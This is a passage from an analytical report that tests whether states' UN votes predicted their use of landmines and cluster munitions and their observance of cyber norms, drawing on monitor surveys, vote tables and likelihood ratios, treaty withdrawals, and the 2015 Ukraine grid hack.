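The 2025 edition found that India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. Transfers are rarer, but the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and Iran advertised fragmentation mines for export.

The clearest evidence that the treaty's members changed their behavior is that 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled landmines in total. A government that has destroyed its stockpile must spend time and money before it can lay mines again. Two members, Greece and Ukraine, missed their destruction deadlines by many years and still hold old stocks.

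Casualty figures are a much poorer guide to what states did. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a rise of 10% on the previous year according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the clearance charity MAG. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured; it is presumably unknown whether the few others survived. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new use, production and acquisition as contributing causes. That fits Myanmar, which had 1,891 casualties and where both the army and its opponents lay mines. It fits Syria less well, since casualties there rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because people were returning to land that the civil war had left full of explosives.

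The total also includes casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode, and from homemade mines, which armed groups often lay. Homemade mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020. The count for factory-made mines is a closer measure of armies' mine use, although some of those mines may have been in the ground for decades.

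### The states that might have used mines

We can test the votes by comparing the December 2024 roll call with the new mine use recorded in the 2026 survey. Among all the states that voted, a yes vote seems to help predict whether a state used mines. One yes-voter, Ukraine, used them, compared with three of the 15 states that abstained or voted no, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. (This excludes Myanmar, for a reason given below.) But the ratio has the weakness described in the first section, because it includes more than 150 states that were never likely to lay mines.

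A narrower group can start with ICBL's 12 producers and possible producers, plus Greece and Ukraine, which still had stocks, and the United States, which had mines to give away. Excluding the five that were neither fighting a war on their own territory nor guarding a border where mines would obviously help (Cuba, Greece, Singapore, the United States and Vietnam) leaves ten states.

Myanmar is one of the ten, but its vote can't be compared with its army's use of mines. In 2024 its UN ambassador still represented the civilian government that the army had overthrown in 2021, and that government and the army were on opposite sides of a civil war.

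| Vote in December 2024 | No new use recorded | New use recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 (Armenia, China) | 1 (Ukraine) |
| Abstained or voted no | 3 (India, Pakistan, South Korea) | 3 (Iran, North Korea, Russia) |

Two of the five restrained states had voted yes (a hit rate of 0.40), as had one of the four users (a false-alarm rate of 0.25). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6, so a yes vote raises the chance of restraint from 56% to 67%. The ratio is still 1.6 when the five states that dropped out are included.

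Other choices change the ratio more. If Myanmar counts as a yes-voter that used mines, the ratio falls to exactly 1, and the vote carries no information. Adding Israel and Syria instead, two abstainers with recent wars and no recorded new use, lowers it to about 1.1. With so few states, a yes vote was at most weak evidence of restraint, and possibly no evidence at all.

Armenia and China, the two states that voted yes but remain outside the treaty, have no recorded landmine use in the period, but neither was fighting a major war. The abstainers split almost evenly. Iran and North Korea reportedly laid mines along their borders, while India, Pakistan and South Korea have no recorded new use. India and Pakistan fought each other in May 2025, but for only four days and mainly with missiles, drones and aircraft. South Korea has produced mines and abstained for decades without fighting a war.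 Its abstention shows that it wants to keep the option of using mines, not that it plans to use them soon.

Ukraine is the only treaty member in the table, but Cambodia, another member, may also have used mines. In July 2025 three Thai soldiers stepped on a mine near the Cambodian border, and several others lost limbs in the following weeks. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new PMN-2 mines, a type Thailand says it does not stock. Cambodia said the mines were left over from earlier wars. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

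Thailand and Cambodia are both parties to the treaty, and Cambodia had hosted its review conference eight months earlier. Thailand followed the treaty's procedure by sending a formal request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia answered in October. The 2026 survey still attributes the mines to unconfirmed actors. Cambodia therefore stays in the restrained column, but only because its responsibility has not been proven.

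### Did the ban spread to states that never joined?

Abstainers and yes-voters might behave alike because the treaty changed both. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that states outside the treaty came to observe much of its core rule, although the United States, Russia and China had all stayed out. On this view, governments felt they had to answer to the treaty's standard whether or not they had accepted it. A state's vote would then be a poor predictor of whether it used landmines, even if the treaty had a large effect on all states.

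Several facts from the years since 2022 fit his argument. The survey recorded new government use by only four of the 31 states still outside the treaty in 2025. The abstainers praise the treaty's aims when they explain their votes. Governments accused of laying mines deny it or promise to investigate, which suggests they expect others to think less of them for it. Laos, which has not joined, said in November 2024 that it would send the treaty's members a voluntary report on its mines.

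But most of the 27 states without recorded use were at peace, and not laying mines in peacetime is a low standard. Israel is a better example for Bower, since it has fought several wars in this period and the survey does not record it laying any new antipersonnel mines. Russia is the clearest example against him, since it had abstained for a quarter of a century and laid mines across much of the front when it began a large land war. Myanmar's army has never observed the rule.

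Another explanation for restraint is that many armies had stopped finding landmines useful. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said his country did not need mines because more modern weapons could achieve the same effect or a greater one. He added that mines did little against armoured units and that soldiers had to watch a minefield day and night. If other commanders had reached the same view, their governments would have acted the same way whether they voted yes, abstained or said nothing. Bower's argument and the military one lead to similar predictions as long as mines seem obsolete, but to different ones once armies want mines again, as happened in eastern Europe.

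### Five members leave

No state had left the treaty before 2025, when five members of both NATO and the European Union gave notice of withdrawal within two months of one another.

| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a stock |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a stock |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Produce and acquire a stock |
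| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Produce |

The dates are from ICBL, and the description of the plans also uses a summary by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington. Lithuania had left the treaty banning cluster munitions earlier that year.

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in a joint statement on 18 March 2025. They said security in the region had fundamentally deteriorated, the threat to NATO states bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April. He said his country faced no immediate military threat, but leaving would give it more ways to prepare for changes.

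All five had voted for the annual resolution before they withdrew, so their votes did not predict the withdrawals. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement that reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty and urged every state to join without delay. Less than six months later Finland's government announced that it was preparing to leave. Estonia and Finland are also on ICBL's list of countries that voted yes for years before joining the treaty, so these two voted yes both before they joined and before they left.

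A forecaster who relied on the advice of these states' armies would also have been wrong. Kalniņš had assessed the question for Latvia and concluded against withdrawal. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that Estonia had no current need to leave to defend itself. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. These expert judgements about military need were public and at most three years old, but the governments still decided to withdraw. Either the threat looked worse by the spring of 2025, or the decision depended more on politics and on what the neighbours were doing than on the value of the weapon.

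A border with Russia would have predicted withdrawal from the treaty better than either votes or military advice. Leaving aside Belarus, Russia's ally, seven European members of the treaty border Russia: Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. Five have withdrawn and Ukraine says it has suspended its obligations. Only Norway remains a fully committed member, and it publicly criticised the withdrawals. The invasion of Ukraine had made the border an obvious factor to consider by 2022, although it is easier to pick out in hindsight. The seven states had voted the same way as Portugal, so their votes could not have distinguished them from it.

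The five governments appear to have changed their UN votes after deciding to leave the treaty. All five gave explanations of vote on the landmine text in the First Committee's 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will, and abstentions in the General Assembly then rose from 14 to 19. The increase of five suggests that these states moved together from yes to abstention, although vote totals cannot show which states moved. If they did, they abstained while still legally bound by the treaty. They had also announced their withdrawal more than six months earlier, so a forecaster would have learned nothing new from the change in their votes.

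The five have broken no rule, and nobody has recorded any of them laying a mine. They all still count as restrained if conduct is measured by use, but their votes failed within months as predictions of production or membership. Finland has moved furthest. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October that the country was taking steps to restart domestic production. *Finland's plan for one million landmines threatens civilians* (Overton, 2026) objects that the plan endangers civilians and weakens the protections the treaty built up. Poland has also spoken of needing up to a million mines for its eastern borders.

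Finland and Poland would say that these mines are meant to deter an invasion, and they may never lay them. Whether they do will depend mostly on Russia. Predicting whether Finland will use mines in the next five years therefore mostly means predicting whether there will be a war, and Finland's old yes votes and more recent position add little to that prediction.

### Ukraine

Ukraine is still a party to the treaty, so its use of mines is a breach and not just a change of policy. The first reports of use date from 2022, when Ukrainian forces allegedly fired rockets carrying small PFM-1 mines into and around the city of Izium, which Russia then occupied. Ukraine said in 2024 that it was complying with its obligations and investigating possible use by its soldiers, and it was still investigating a year later.

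Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Ukraine requested American antipersonnel mines and received them in November and December 2024, and that public information suggests it is also making its own, including some that drones can drop. Acquiring mines breaches the treaty regardless of what happened at Izium. Ukraine had also never finished destroying its Soviet-era stock, which the treaty required by June 2010.

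Ukraine's legal position changed only after this. On 29 June 2025, Ukraine announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty*. But states cannot leave the treaty during an armed conflict, so in July Ukraine's parliament passed a law suspending the treaty until the war ends. The government notified the UN on 18 July.

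The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine relies on a general rule in the law of treaties that lets a state suspend some agreements after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argues that it gave up mines while trusting the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that it could no longer rely on that promise after Russia invaded.

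ICBL replies that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and accepts no reservations, so Ukraine knew when it joined that the ban would apply in war, even one that another state started. ICBL has the better argument on the text. A ban on a battlefield weapon would achieve little if an enemy attack were enough to suspend it. But Ukraine describes the political problem accurately. It accepted the ban when it had a promise of security, and it now faces an army that never accepted the ban and has mined Ukrainian territory on a huge scale.

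Ukraine may still have been sincere when it voted yes, but nobody could have predicted from those votes how it would behave after Russia, which had abstained every year, invaded.

### The United States

American policy has changed direction repeatedly while the American vote stayed the same. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, four years before it introduced its resolution for a ban. After the treaty opened for signature, it abstained on the annual resolution every year through 2024. During that time:

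- in 2014 the Obama administration ruled out using the mines anywhere except the Korean peninsula
- in 2020 the Trump administration lifted that restriction
- in June 2022 the Biden administration restored it, and promised not to export the mines or help other states do anything the treaty forbids outside Korea
- on 20 November 2024 the same administration announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

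The last decision, to send mines to Ukraine, contradicted the 2022 policy and apparently ended a 32-year export ban. The administration announced a second transfer on 2 December 2024, the day of the Assembly's annual vote on the ban. The United States abstained, as it had both when its policy was close to the treaty's and when it was much further away. ICBL does not list Ukraine, which was legally bound by the treaty, among the states that abstained that day.

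The United States abstained under all these policies, so its abstention is almost useless for predicting the next one. The abstention correctly indicated that the United States would not join the treaty, but the list of parties already showed that. American policy statements were more specific, but they stopped being accurate within two and a half years because a president can reverse a policy alone.

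In October 2026 the United States changed its vote and opposed the resolution alongside Russia. The change came almost two years after the transfers to Ukraine, so it did not predict them. It is also not strong evidence of a plan to lay mines, because the United States opposed several other texts on conventional weapons the same afternoon.

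## Did states that voted against cluster munitions stop using them?

Joining the treaty that bans cluster munitions has been a much better sign of restraint than voting for it. Researchers have not confirmed any use by a member since states adopted the treaty in 2008. Thailand, which never joined, used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025 and voted for the ban that November.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these explosives fail to go off and can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its members from using, producing, transferring or stockpiling these weapons and gives them eight years to destroy any they hold, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

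Like the landmine treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions came from talks outside the UN, which Norway and other supporters began in late 2006. By September 2026 it had 112 parties, and another 12 states had signed without ratifying.

### Ten years of votes

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2015 on a resolution supporting the convention, according to its *Implementation of the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025). The table shows three of those years. The earliest figures come from the convention's website and are probably from 2018.

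| Vote | Yes | No | Abstain | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, c. 2018 | 139 | 1 | 39 | 14 |
| General Assembly, c. 2018 | 144 | 1 | 38 | 10 |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 139 | 1 | 38 | 15 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 121 | 1 | 33 | 38 |
| First Committee, 4 November 2025 | 131 | 2 | 41 | 19 |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 138 | 2 | 35 | 18 |

Support appears to have risen by 17 states in a year based on the two most recent Assembly votes, but to have fallen by eight based on the committee votes. The committee votes are the better guide here because 38 states are missing from the Assembly's 2024 tally, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Implementation of the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024). Only nine were missing from the vote on autonomous weapons the same day. By Coggins and Morse's test, at least 29 governments would have deliberately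 skipped the cluster munition vote, but a problem with the voting or the recording seems more likely. In the committee votes, support was the same in 2024 as in about 2018 and then slipped.

Russia cast the only vote against the resolution in the First Committee in 2024. The United States joined it a year later, and both governments had asked for the vote to be held, according to Reaching Critical Will. The resolution still attracts far more abstentions than the landmine one, with 35 compared with 19 in the Assembly in 2025. Many of the abstaining states make cluster munitions or could make them, including India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea, Poland, Romania and Türkiye. But the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) also shows abstentions by Burundi, Lesotho and Somalia, which are parties to the convention, so an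 abstention does not reliably show that a state is outside the treaty.

The opposite mistake, assuming that a yes vote means a state has joined the convention, is much easier to make. The convention has 112 parties, but 138 states voted yes in December 2025, so at least 26 of them were not bound by it. At least 14 had not signed it. China, Singapore and Thailand, which are not parties, voted yes in committee.

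### Who used the weapon

The 2026 edition of *Cluster Munition Monitor*, an annual survey by a coalition that campaigns for the ban, names five governments as users of cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. None of them is a party to the treaty banning the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) summarises the survey.

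Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Russia has voted against the resolution and Ukraine abstained in 2025, so their use of the weapons did not contradict those votes. North Korean cluster munitions have also reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) could not establish whether Russian or North Korean troops had fired them.

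Iran also abstained. In June 2025 Israel accused it of firing a ballistic missile with a cluster warhead, and the survey at the time reported this only as an allegation. The 2026 edition treats Iranian use as established and finds that Iran repeatedly struck Israel with cluster munitions in 2026.

Since about 2022, Myanmar's armed forces have dropped domestically made cluster bombs, and their targets have included schools in rebel-held areas, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025). Myanmar is recorded as voting yes, but its envoy still represents the civilian government that the army overthrew.

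Thailand is the clearest mismatch between vote and conduct. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reported that the Thai military appeared to admit using cluster munitions in the border conflict with Cambodia. Thailand then voted for a resolution supporting a ban on them, while Cambodia, where the munitions landed, abstained. The votes alone would have suggested that Cambodia was the more likely user.

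The survey's 2025 edition also recorded new use in Syria, according to Particle News' *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 finds 1200 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. The 2026 edition does not list Syria among the five users, and Syria did not vote in the 2025 committee.

Several other accusations remain unproven. In The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), a researcher for the survey described alleged Israeli use in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, and alleged use in Iran in 2026 by Israel, the United States or both. The survey's team could not verify any of these allegations. Nukta also reports accusations against Pakistan and Yemen's Houthi rebels. MAG (2026) includes Lebanon, Iran and Afghanistan among the places where new use is believed or suspected to have left unexploded submunitions, which makes the accusations more plausible but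 doesn't identify who was responsible. Who was responsible matters for the comparison below because Israel and Pakistan abstained in 2025 and the United States voted no.

### American transfers and purchases

Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, all before it started voting against the resolution. As of September 2025, the administration that cast that year's no vote had made no reported transfers. If a no vote signalled a greater willingness to export, the transfers would be expected to follow the vote.

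Purchases fit the vote better. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions and deliver them to the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. The United States voted no about two months after the contract, by which time a forecaster watching arms deals would already have known about the purchase. The no vote is also weak evidence of U.S. plans for cluster munitions, because the United States opposed many other texts in the committee that autumn, including one on youth and disarmament.

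Exports may now resume. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. In August 2026, the State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 US-made cluster munitions.

### How good is the record of the treaty's members?

The members' record has two parts, and the evidence for them differs.

Forty-two parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed all the stocks they declared, 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to Mines Action Canada. They had finished by 2023. The convention has no inspectors, so these figures rely on governments' own reports. But hiding a militarily useful stock would mean keeping storage sites, maintenance crews and trained units secret for years, and a government that wanted the weapon could have stayed out of the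 treaty, as many did. Greece and Ukraine, which missed their deadlines for destroying landmines, never joined this convention. Its complete record on destruction is therefore partly due to which states joined.

Second, no party has been confirmed to have used cluster munitions since May 2008. They are harder to use secretly than landmines. A strike leaves casings and dozens or hundreds of small explosives, some unexploded, and investigators can often identify the model from a photograph. If a party's army had used them on a large scale in those 18 years, somebody would very probably have documented it.

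The record shows no confirmed use by a member of the convention. This is a slightly weaker claim than no use, because a few strikes in a remote war could be missed, or found but not attributed. That may already have happened in northern Mali, where somebody used cluster munitions in May 2026 and the survey's researchers could not confirm who. Mali is a party to the convention, voted yes in committee in both 2024 and 2025, and has fought armed groups in the north with Russian help. If its own forces were responsible, this would be the first confirmed use by a member. If Russian forces were responsible, there would still be the question of whether Mali had helped them.

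### Ratifiers, yes-voters and abstainers

In the landmine case, too few treaty members could be placed in the at-risk group to compare joining the treaty with voting. For cluster munitions, the 42 parties that destroyed stockpiles are a natural group for that comparison, since each had the weapon and gave it up.

For states outside the treaty, the table starts with the 17 that the 2025 survey listed as producing cluster munitions or not having ruled out production. It leaves out Myanmar, for the reason given above, and North Korea, which did not vote in the 2025 committee. It adds Thailand and Ukraine, which were not on the list but clearly had the weapon.

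| Position in November 2025 | States | Confirmed use, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Evidence of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party that had destroyed a stockpile | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-party, voted yes | 3 (China, Singapore, Thailand) | 1 (Thailand) | 1 (China) |
| Non-party, abstained or voted no | 14 | 3 (Iran, Russia, Ukraine) | 6 (India, Israel, Poland, Romania, Russia, South Korea) |

The votes fell in the middle of the survey's year, and Thailand's admission came before its vote. This therefore compares votes with conduct at about the same time, which isn't a true test of whether votes predict conduct.

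Among the 17 non-parties, two of the 13 restrained states had voted yes (a hit rate of 0.15), as had one of the four users (a false-alarm rate of 0.25). The likelihood ratio is 0.6, which would make a yes vote a mild warning sign. Nobody should believe this, because it depends on a handful of decisions about what to count:

- Thailand and Ukraine are in the group partly because they used the weapon, which is the hindsight problem described in the first section. Without them no yes-voter used it, so the false-alarm rate is zero and the ratio becomes infinite.
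- If they stay in, and the accusations against Israel, Pakistan and the United States are all true, the ratio is 1.4.

One or two states can move the result from one side of 1 to the other, so it doesn't support a conclusion. The production data are no clearer, since one of the three states that voted yes and six of the other 14 make the weapon.

The ratio is much higher when it covers all the states in the 2025 committee vote except Myanmar. Of the 169 states that did not use cluster munitions, 129 (76%) had voted yes, compared with one of the four that did (25%), which gives a ratio of about 3. The landmine votes produced a similar figure. But at least 90 of those yes-voters were parties to the convention. The vote appears informative mainly because it roughly matches treaty membership, which a forecaster can check directly.

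None of the 42 parties used cluster munitions during the year, while 4 of the 17 non-parties did. If each party had been as likely to use them as a non-party, the probability of no use among the 42 would be (13/17)⁴², or about 1 in 80,000, so chance alone can't explain the gap. But this assumes that the two groups were equally likely to be in a war where the weapon would help, and they weren't. If only five of the 42 had been in such a war, the probability of no use would be (13/17)⁵, or about 26%, and the clean record would be unremarkable. With ten such states, it would be about 7%.

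The right number is a matter of judgement. Some members have fought since they joined. Britain and France bombed Libya in 2011 and later Islamic State, but they controlled the air and had little need for a weapon that covers a wide area. Few members have had to stop a large ground offensive, the situation in which Ukraine asked for cluster munitions. The members' record over 18 years is better evidence than a single year's, but in most of those years they faced little pressure to use cluster munitions.

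Membership in the convention is still a far better guide to which states use cluster munitions than the vote is. A yes vote adds almost no information about a state that has joined, and it deserves very little weight when it comes from an armed state that has not, even if that state's delegate cites humanitarian aims. A later section considers whether the convention restrained its members or only attracted states that were already restrained.

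### Lithuania

Lithuania joined the convention in 2011 and is the only state to have left it. Its parliament approved withdrawal in July 2024 by 103 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that the convention restricted the country's defence capabilities, and his deputy said that security had deteriorated substantially since 2011, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*.

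| Date | What Lithuania did |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Joined the convention |
| July 2024 | Parliament approved withdrawal |
| 5 November 2024 | Abstained in the First Committee, while still a party |
| 6 March 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
| 4 November 2025 | Abstained in the First Committee, as a non-party |

The voting sheet from the UN General Assembly (2024) records the first of these abstentions, by a treaty member four months before its exit. Almost four months before the abstention, the country's parliament had voted publicly and by a huge majority to leave. As with the landmine withdrawals, the UN vote followed a decision that had already been made, so it gave no early warning.

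The second abstention had another cause. Lithuania's *Explanation of Vote* (2025) said that the country respected the convention's humanitarian objectives but could not accept limits on its self-defence that Russia did not share. It also objected that the resolution expressed regret over withdrawals instead of stressing the security situation that led to them. This criticism of Lithuania in the resolution gave it a reason to abstain even if it never acquires cluster munitions.

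Lithuania might not acquire any cluster munitions. It is not among the nine countries where the 2026 survey found evidence of production, and nobody has reported it using the weapon. There is still no confirmed case of a state using cluster munitions after ratifying the treaty, and Lithuania is the only one of the 113 states that have ever joined to withdraw. That rate is low, but the risk of withdrawal varies among members. It is close to zero for a Pacific island state and was evidently much higher for a member that borders Russia.

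The cluster munition votes were also a sign, though far from a reliable one, of which states would leave the landmine ban. Estonia and Finland abstained on the cluster munition resolution in November 2024 while still supporting the landmine ban at the UN, and announced months later that they would leave the ban. Both had stayed outside the cluster munition convention, so they had already shown reluctance to give up weapons that might slow an invasion. Greece and Romania had joined them in an earlier statement explaining their votes on cluster munitions, but neither has left the landmine ban.

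### Allies' weapons on members' territory

Most of the evidence so far concerns what a state does with its own weapons. A member can refrain from supplying or using cluster munitions itself and still make it easier for an ally to do so.

The convention forbids members to assist anyone in doing what it bans, but it doesn't mention transit. A separate article lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, though they must make their best efforts to discourage that use. Members have long disagreed about whether they may let an ally move cluster munitions through their territory or store them at a base there.

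German media reported in 2024 that some of the cluster munitions the United States sent to Ukraine had come from a US Army depot in Germany. Germany is one of the convention's firmest supporters, judging by its votes and membership. It is a party, has destroyed its own stock and was among the sponsors of the 2025 resolution. Stopping the shipments would have meant obstructing its most important ally's aid to a country under invasion, which would have been much harder than giving up a weapon its own army no longer wanted.

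Tolerating that transit would breach the ban on assistance if the ban is read strictly, but not if it is read narrowly. Either way, Germany's support for the convention predicted what its own forces would do much better than what it would let the United States do from German soil.

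## Did agreeing to UN cyber norms restrain state hacking?

Every UN member has agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure by hacking, but some have done it anyway. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to follow norms that included this one. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence.

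No state voted against the norms, so we can't use agreement to distinguish states that hack power grids from states that don't. Later votes on cyber security divided the Assembly, but mostly over who should run the talks.

### Eleven voluntary norms

Experts from 20 states, including Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Israel, drew up the norms and published them in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Several norms concern cooperation, such as helping a state whose infrastructure is under attack and reporting software flaws responsibly. Others concern restraint, such as not knowingly letting anyone use a state's territory for wrongful hacking and not interfering with other countries' cyber emergency response teams. Under the infrastructure norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure"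 or stops it from serving the public.

The infrastructure norm leaves governments a lot of freedom. It covers only activity that breaks a state's obligations under international law, so a government that regards its attack as lawful self-defence can argue that the norm doesn't apply. The norm also may not cover damage that spreads further than the hackers intended, or support for a criminal gang unless someone can prove that the government knew what the gang was doing. The experts did not define critical infrastructure or mention hacking into a power company and waiting, which may be the most common preparation for an attack.

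The UN experts who drafted the eleven norms described them all as voluntary and non-binding, and wrote that the norms do not limit anything international law otherwise allows. In the same report, the experts noted that a number of states were developing military hacking capabilities.

Agreeing to the norms demanded little of at least one of the most capable states. Grigsby notes in *The 2015 GGE Report* that the American government had already been promoting a series of them. This is the selection effect again, since a state that helps choose the rules tends to choose ones it can accept.

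### Agreement without variation

The Assembly endorsed the experts' report in resolution 70/237, which it adopted without a vote, according to the voting record (UN General Assembly, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 2015). If we count consensus as a yes from every state, then every state had agreed, whether or not it later attacked infrastructure. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 1, and agreement doesn't help predict which states will attack, however many do. The Assembly's consensus resolutions on civilian AI have the same limitation.

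Consensus makes it just as hard to tell whether the norms changed anything. With landmines and cluster munitions, researchers can at least compare treaty members with states that stayed out. No state stayed out of the cyber norms, so the obvious comparison is between the years before and after 2015. But hacking tools, the number of connected devices and relations between the great powers were also changing over those years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the norms.

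Comparing attacks on different kinds of targets might work better. The norms cover attacks on power grids and emergency response teams, but not ordinary spying on foreign ministries. If the norms had any effect, attacks on the protected targets should have grown more slowly than attacks on the rest. Slower growth would be suggestive at best, since governments have other reasons to avoid blacking out a city.

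*National Survey of Implementation of United Nations General Assembly Resolution 70/237*, an April 2020 proposal published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), would have had states report how they were carrying out the experts' recommendations. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, now runs a national cyber survey. Answers to such a survey are more useful than a consensus because they differ between states. But they mostly concern laws, agencies and defences, and governments are unlikely to disclose their own hacking of targets such as foreign power companies.

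### The votes that divided states

In 2018 the consensus broke down over procedure. Russia and the United States each put forward a resolution on how to continue the work, and the Assembly adopted both.

| Resolution | Sponsor | First Committee (yes-no-abstain) | General Assembly (yes-no-abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73/27 | Russia | 109-45-16 | 119-46-14 |
| 73/266 | United States | 139-11-18 | 138-12-16 |

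The committee figures come from a United Nations press release. The General Assembly figures come from its voting records, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018) and *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security* (2018).

Russia's resolution set up a working group, open to every state, to develop the norms further by consensus, while the American resolution continued the small expert groups. Neither required any government to stop hacking. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea voted for the Russian text, and the United States, Britain, Israel and Ukraine voted against it. That vote is a poor measure of support for cyber restraint, because it would put North Korea among the supporters and Britain among the opponents.

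The civil society network APC found that states voted largely along regional lines. Western states opposed the text, eastern Europe split, and most of Latin America, Asia and Africa supported it. Many Western governments did not want to negotiate norms in a new UN body, and some worried that Russia's draft distorted the norms already agreed. Of the 20 states whose experts had written those norms three years earlier, ten voted yes, eight voted no, and Brazil and South Korea abstained.

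A vote on cybercrime that November divided states in much the same way. The committee responsible approved another Russian proposal by 85 to 55, with 29 abstentions. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) compared the result with the think tank's earlier classification of countries. Every country classed as favouring a global and open internet voted no, and nearly every country classed as favouring state control voted yes. These votes are therefore good evidence of a government's views on who should govern the internet.

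Many governments declined to take sides in 2018. At least 64 of the Assembly's 193 members must have voted for both resolutions, which received 119 and 138 yes votes (119 + 138 − 193 = 64). For these states, a yes vote probably meant only that they were willing to attend further talks.

Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the norms. By then Russia had won another divided vote, which created a second working group to run until 2025. Russia and the United States still sponsored a joint resolution in autumn 2021, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in December. Less than three months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and attacked a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. The return to consensus reflected better relations between diplomats in New York and did not predict the invasion or the satellite attack.

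The second working group finished in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes deep divisions and last-minute edits before states adopted the group's final report. They agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It follows six rounds of expert groups since 2004 and two working groups, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The new body works in five-year cycles and meets twice a year, once in plenary and once in thematic groups (Global Partners Digital, 2026).

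The Assembly also endorsed this outcome without a vote, so the only differences on record are in the statements governments made alongside it. Reaching Critical Will lists five states that explained their positions in committee: Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Israel and the United States. Treating an explanation as a warning sign would have picked out three experienced hacking powers (Iran, Israel and the United States) but missed Russia and China, which Western governments accuse of hacking most often.

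At the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026, Russia called for stronger, legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Earlier that month, Britain and the European Union had publicly blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy system. Russia may sincerely want a treaty that would also bind the United States, or it may prefer a long negotiation to a discussion of its conduct. Either way, its proposal is poor evidence of restraint.

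### Ukraine, NotPetya and Viasat

The hackers who cut power in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had prepared for months. They sent infected emails to staff at electricity distribution companies, stole passwords, and studied the systems operators used to control the network. On the day, they took over the operators' screens at three companies and opened the circuit breakers. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Crews restored power within about six hours, largely by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

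The Assembly's endorsement of the norms that day was a coincidence and proves little, because the Assembly adopts a text on cyber security almost every December, so any large attack will fall within a year of one. It matters more that Russia's expert had joined the consensus on the infrastructure norm in June, around the time of the preparations or soon before, and the operation still went ahead.

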